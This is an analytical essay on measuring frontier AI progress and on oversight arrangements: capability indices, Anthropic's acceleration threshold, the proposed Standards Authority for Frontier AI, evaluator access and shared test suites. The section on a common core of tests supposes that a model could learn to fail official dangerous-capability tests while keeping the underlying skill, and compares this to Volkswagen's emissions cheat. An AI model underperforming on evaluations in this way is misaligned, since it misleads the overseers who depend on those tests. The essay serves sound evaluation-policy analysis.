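Small errors in capability become large errors in hours, because the conversion is exponential. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, converted the model's lead over Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of METR's 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6, which gave 87 hours. METR could not check this in the spring because its tasks were too short. In November, its new tasks put GPT-6 Astra, released months after Mythos Preview, at about one working week, so 87 hours was probably much too high. An error of 5 points would turn 44 hours into 87.

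### Anthropic's private version

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI systems that greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic assesses this by asking whether its models have doubled the rate of progress, which is hard to measure directly. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 report on this risk and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the report's evidence was a survey on how staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such effects.

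A capability index offers a different kind of evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research. If it is, the line through models' scores over time should become steeper. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to test this and reports the results in its system cards. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, another page of the web summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes the method. Anthropic combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, covering about 300 models. It then fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one.

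The public and private indices share few scores, so their values are not directly comparable. Anthropic (2026) changed the naming in its Mythos Preview card on 8 April to make clear that the index there was its own version rather than the public leaderboard. This is the problem of lab A and lab B again. Anthropic can place its models on its own scale, but outsiders can't firmly connect that scale to the one they use for other developers' models.

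The choice of index affected whether Mythos Preview looked ahead of trend. Anthropic's earlier models had gained about 13.6 points a year on its private index, according to its card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 above it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before Epoch AI had published an official value, reported outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on trend on the public index.

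The private tests may have been harder, and so better able to measure a large improvement. They may also have favoured the kinds of work Anthropic trains its models for. Readers can't tell which, because they can't see the tests. The link would be much stronger if Anthropic published results for several other labs' models on a sample of its private benchmarks.

Anthropic at first treated Mythos Preview as a one-time jump. With only one model above the trend line, that was as reasonable as assuming a faster trend. By November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its card for Mythos 5.2 that a "change of slope" now fitted the scores better. Mowshowitz reports that the estimated speed-up was 1.88, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28, and reached 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated fits. Anthropic still said it believed that using the model internally did not double the rate of its AI research.

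Mowshowitz objected that such a result can't rule out a doubling, and he is right about the arithmetic. An estimate just below a threshold, with a range extending well above it, is less reassuring than a model failing an easy rule-out test. It would have helped if Anthropic had said in advance whether it would act on the central estimate or the upper end of the range.

The slope is only indirect evidence of whether AI tools are speeding up research, though. Progress could accelerate because a lab bought more computing power, even if AI tools contributed nothing. AI tools could also speed up research while other obstacles kept the slope the same. The index doesn't identify the cause of a change in pace, so it needs to be combined with records of what the models did inside the company.

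According to Mowshowitz, the day after the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the document it had filed for its stock market listing to say it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected, because its policy applies when it either observes or expects the acceleration. It is unclear how much the index contributed to that decision, but this is at least an example of a lab adapting an outside method for an important risk assessment.

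### What one number hides

Two models often rank in a different order on different benchmarks, which would happen only by chance if a single capability determined every score. An index that gives each model one value can't reproduce both orders. For example, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 65.5% to 61.2% on a coding benchmark but lost by 41.4% to 53.9% on a benchmark of business tasks.

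Some of this unevenness is systematic. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares models' general values with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. In most generations, Anthropic's models have done better in software engineering than their general values suggest. They have done worse in mathematics, though the gap was within 1 point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two numbers per model explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general capability, and the second was high for models that were strong at coding but weak at mathematics and at interpreting images, as Claude models often were.

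The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight without adding any information. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, the trend remained upward, but the estimated rate of progress ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year.

All the selections came from the same pool, which contains a lot of mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. METR's disappointing results on open-ended tasks give this some support. The separate subject indices can't test it, because the method scales them all to the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. They can show that a model is better at coding than at mathematics relative to other models, but not that models have improved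 faster at coding.

### General ability and dangerous skills

A single score is less useful for risk assessment than for tracking progress, because a lab's risk thresholds concern particular skills. The 38 benchmarks in the paper include only one cyberattack test, Cybench, and no test of practical virology. A model could get much better at cyberattacks or practical virology without its overall score changing much.

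Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to release widely, appears to be a case of this. Outside estimates put it on trend on the general index, but it was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber benchmarks, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

The general index has some use in risk assessment, though it can't replace tests of the skill in question. It predicted METR's time horizons well, and the ability to work alone on long tasks matters for several threat models. A lab can also use it to spot when a new model is so much more capable than the last that old safety results no longer apply.

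Linking may be better used to combine many tests of one dangerous skill, as the cyber index does. This could work for biology too, because SecureBio already runs the same four sets of questions on models from several labs, which provides the overlap that linking requires. Ho and colleagues' method uses only each model's average score on a benchmark, so SecureBio could contribute results without revealing any questions. Refusals would still distort the results unless labs provided scores from helpful-only models on enough of the same tests.

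## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Researchers would need linking much less if every lab ran the same tests under the same conditions. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an industry body to set common testing standards, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They had not decided whether it would test models itself, and outsiders' ability to compare the results largely depends on that decision.

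### What is confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In July, Hassabis proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would check leading models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

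Nearly everything else comes from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet, The Information. Its first report, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, says that the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate. A second, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, says that the body is planned to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Other outlets repeated these details, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that TNW had not verified them.

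According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how labs' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group was also debating whether SAFA should run its own tests alongside the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test leading models thoroughly. Li Jia's Chinese-language report *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with an AI safety organisation* adds that the group had not decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

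The companies originally wanted federal oversight. OpenAI's June proposal for a national framework included a stronger CAISI, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes. But a draft executive order on a public-private body stalled, which Li links to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three labs to reach agreement within the industry first.

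Without government backing, SAFA would be much weaker than FINRA. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join FINRA. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a government agency approves its rules. Stan reports that SAFA's enforcement powers are still unspecified. If membership is voluntary, a lab that dislikes a result could leave.

In October, a news aggregator reported that SAFA had formally launched. This is weak evidence without a statement from any of the three companies, so SAFA is best treated as still only a plan in early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's call.

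### Access and comparable results

Other arrangements already let outsiders examine models, but most do little to make results comparable. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of evaluator access. At level 1, evaluators can send prompts and read answers (black-box access) and get minimal information about the model. At level 2, they have grey-box access and get substantial information. At level 3, they can access the model's internal workings (white-box access) and get comprehensive information.

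Comparing one lab's model with another's requires the same tasks, scoring and harness, as well as similar access at each lab. Suppose two models would each answer 70% of a biology test correctly if they never refused. One lab supplies a helpful-only version, and the other supplies a model that refuses 30% of the questions. If refusals are marked wrong and the refused questions are typical of the test, the scores will be 70% and 49%.

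| Arrangement | Access for outsiders | Comparable results? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "Appropriate", with no level specified | No, labs choose the tests |
| White House accord | An auditor for each company, with no level specified | No |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Probably between levels 2 and 3 | No, unless other labs admit evaluators for the same tests |
| SAFA as a standard-setter | Depends on each lab | Partly |
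| SAFA as a tester | At least level 1 | Yes, for labs that take part |
| Outsiders run all published benchmarks | Level 1 for most tests | Yes |

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for labs to show that they comply with the AI Act. Labs that sign its safety chapter agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations for the most serious risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Two labs could therefore comply fully and still publish scores that aren't comparable.

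The White House accord, which six companies signed in September, also provides for oversight of each company separately. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find that every company has good controls without running the same test on any two models.

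The UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 plan concerns best practice. Shared methods remove some accidental differences between scores, but labs would also have to run the same tasks for their scores to be comparable.

It is also unclear what a standard should cover. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, see significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it. A testing standard could specify the tasks, the harness, the report's contents or the tester's qualifications. STREAM already sets out what a report on chemical and biological tests should contain. SAFA's four reported functions include qualifications for auditors but no common tasks.

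### Evaluators inside the labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

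On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The restriction on architecture probably keeps them below level 3, although they can learn much more about how the company works than most testers with access to a model's internals.

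Anthropic is developing its own three tiers for evaluators, which, unlike Charnock and colleagues' levels, also cover the right to publish. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

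One weakness of borrowed tests is that the lab's own staff still do the elicitation. Embedded evaluators could help by checking how hard the staff tried, whether they discarded any runs and which version of the model they tested. But this mainly produces a judgement about one company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

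The evaluators' independence is also in question. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what those reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more flexible. It says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than those for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve.

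### Whether companies act on outside findings

Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much effect on companies' decisions. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* provides the first broad evidence on whether outside evaluations affect those decisions. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, and the paper classifies 211 of them as possible safety hazards under the developers' own policies.

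Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and the company documented it publicly and credited the evaluation.

This definition is strict, since a company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded. If companies had made such fixes for a third of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be about 43% instead of 14%. After SecureBio found a gap in an OpenAI model's refusals, OpenAI supplied an updated model. This happened after the study period, but even during that period the update would have counted only if OpenAI itself had documented the fix and credited SecureBio.

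The study is therefore strong evidence that companies seldom respond in a way outsiders can verify, but weaker evidence about how often they respond at all. It would also help to know how often companies act on the findings of their own tests, but outsiders can't calculate this because they don't see all the findings.

Governments did little more. The researchers identified some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. Even if SAFA never tested a model, it could do some of this by requiring members to respond publicly to each serious finding within a fixed time.

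### The comparison with Euro NCAP

Some people want outside organisations to run every benchmark that labs publish, under the same conditions for all models. They compare this to Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars sold in Europe. Euro NCAP publishes its procedures, applies them to cars from many manufacturers and awards up to five stars. It tightens its requirements every few years, so ratings from different periods aren't equivalent.

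This arrangement would have prevented many of the problems with SWE-bench Verified. Labs could not have left out different tasks, used different numbers of trials or changed the tools between models. Level 1 access is enough for most coding and mathematics benchmarks, because the tester needs only the interface that customers use.

The comparison with cars is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities. A crash tester can buy a car from a dealer, but labs don't sell helpful-only models. An outside tester would need the lab's cooperation to get one, and the lab would have good reasons to restrict its use. A tester might also run an unfamiliar model badly, as OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes did in their joint exercise. It would help to publish one score from a common harness and another from the developer's own, as ARC Prize does.

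Labs would still need to run their own tests, because they need to detect a dangerous capability while they can still change the model. Car makers likewise crash their own prototypes long before Euro NCAP tests the finished car. When OpenAI tested Astra against a browser and an operating system, it also found a capability that Irregular's external suite had not shown. If outsiders ran all the published benchmarks, readers could compare models more easily, but a lab that relied only on those scores would have worse information about risk.

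### Who writes the rules

Whoever chooses the official tests gains power. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public.

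In a law review article, Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies describe their benchmarks and evaluations as standards in order to make corporate expertise seem more legitimate. SAFA could have the same effect if its founders' existing tests became the official ones. A test that suits one lab's harness or training methods would then look like a neutral measure.

Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be part of SAFA's first round of assessments, but could be covered later if their models became capable enough. This would spare them the cost at first, but they might later have to follow rules they had no part in writing, which is close to what Gomez fears. Giving smaller developers and independent researchers a vote on the tests from the start would be better than exempting them.

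Cost is a separate objection. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, criticised Amodei's plan for legislation as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups can't. Ya Libnan quotes him as arguing that big labs can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that such costs are unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use.

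Suppose a full set of official tests costs $1 million per model. A large lab could easily afford this, but a company that adapts a model for each of 100 customers would have to pay $100 million. With a $5,000 rule-out test, the company could screen all 100 models for $500,000, and if five of them then needed the full set, the total would be $5.5 million. This is still a lot for a small company, but exempting all small models would be risky, because users can remove the safeguards from models they download.

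### Time before release

Outside testing can delay a release. SecureBio needed 18 days from getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra to delivering its final report, and METR's time horizon measurements usually take at least one or two weeks. Labs have often given evaluators less time than that.

A three-week wait matters little for technical progress. At the recent rate of about 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models gain about 0.9 points in that time, well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. The commercial cost may be larger, because a rival could release first. If all member labs had to wait equally long, the wait would not put any of them behind another, but they could all lose ground to developers outside the scheme.

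Evaluators can also start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. They have to repeat these tests because results can change between versions. For example, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed an industrial attack simulation that no earlier model had completed.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further by proposing laws on risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the government could block models it judged unsafe, and that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would address a risk from internal use, which testing before public release can miss because a lab may use a model for months before customers get it. The laws would also bind developers that declined to join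 SAFA.

### A common core and varied tests

A single official test suite gives labs a reason to train their models for it. This inflates scores on coding tests. Labs want low scores on dangerous-capability tests, so the worry there is that a model will learn to refuse or fail the official tasks while still being able to do similar ones.

Volkswagen did something like this with its diesel cars. In 2015, American regulators announced that the cars' software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and repeating the official test would not have revealed it.

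A shared suite also gives every lab the same blind spots. Suppose five labs each have a dangerous model, and any one test misses 30% of such models. If each lab uses its own test, the tests err independently, but if all five use the official suite, it either catches all five models or misses all five.

| Tests that each lab runs | Average number missed | Chance of missing at least one | Chance of missing all five |
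|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test only | 1.5 | 83% | 0.2% |
| The official suite only | 1.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 0.45 | 25% | 0.07% |

On average, the official suite alone misses as many dangerous models as the separate tests do, but it misses them all at once. That is worse if society could cope with one such model but not five. If a single undetected model could cause a catastrophe, the official suite is better than the separate tests because it is less likely to miss any. Using both is best in every column. The real advantage would be smaller because labs' own tests also share some blind spots.

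SAFA's choice of advisers could add to the shared errors. Its reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both are well qualified, but if the same few experts advise the standards body, the government's testing centre and the outside evaluators, all three may overlook the same danger. Li notes that SAFA's planners had not yet approached some of the people on their list.

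The best arrangement is probably a small core of tests that every lab runs, alongside its own tests and those of several outside groups. The body in charge could keep some of the core tasks secret, as SecureBio does with its holdout set, and replace tasks as they saturate. To keep the trend continuous, it would have to run both the old and new versions on several models.

A common core would also make in-house tests easier to interpret. In Ho and colleagues' method, a new test has two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope. A lab could estimate both by running the test on at least two of its own models that differ in ability and have already been tested on the core, though more models would make the estimates more reliable. It could then publish scores from a private test on the same scale as everyone else's, without revealing the questions.
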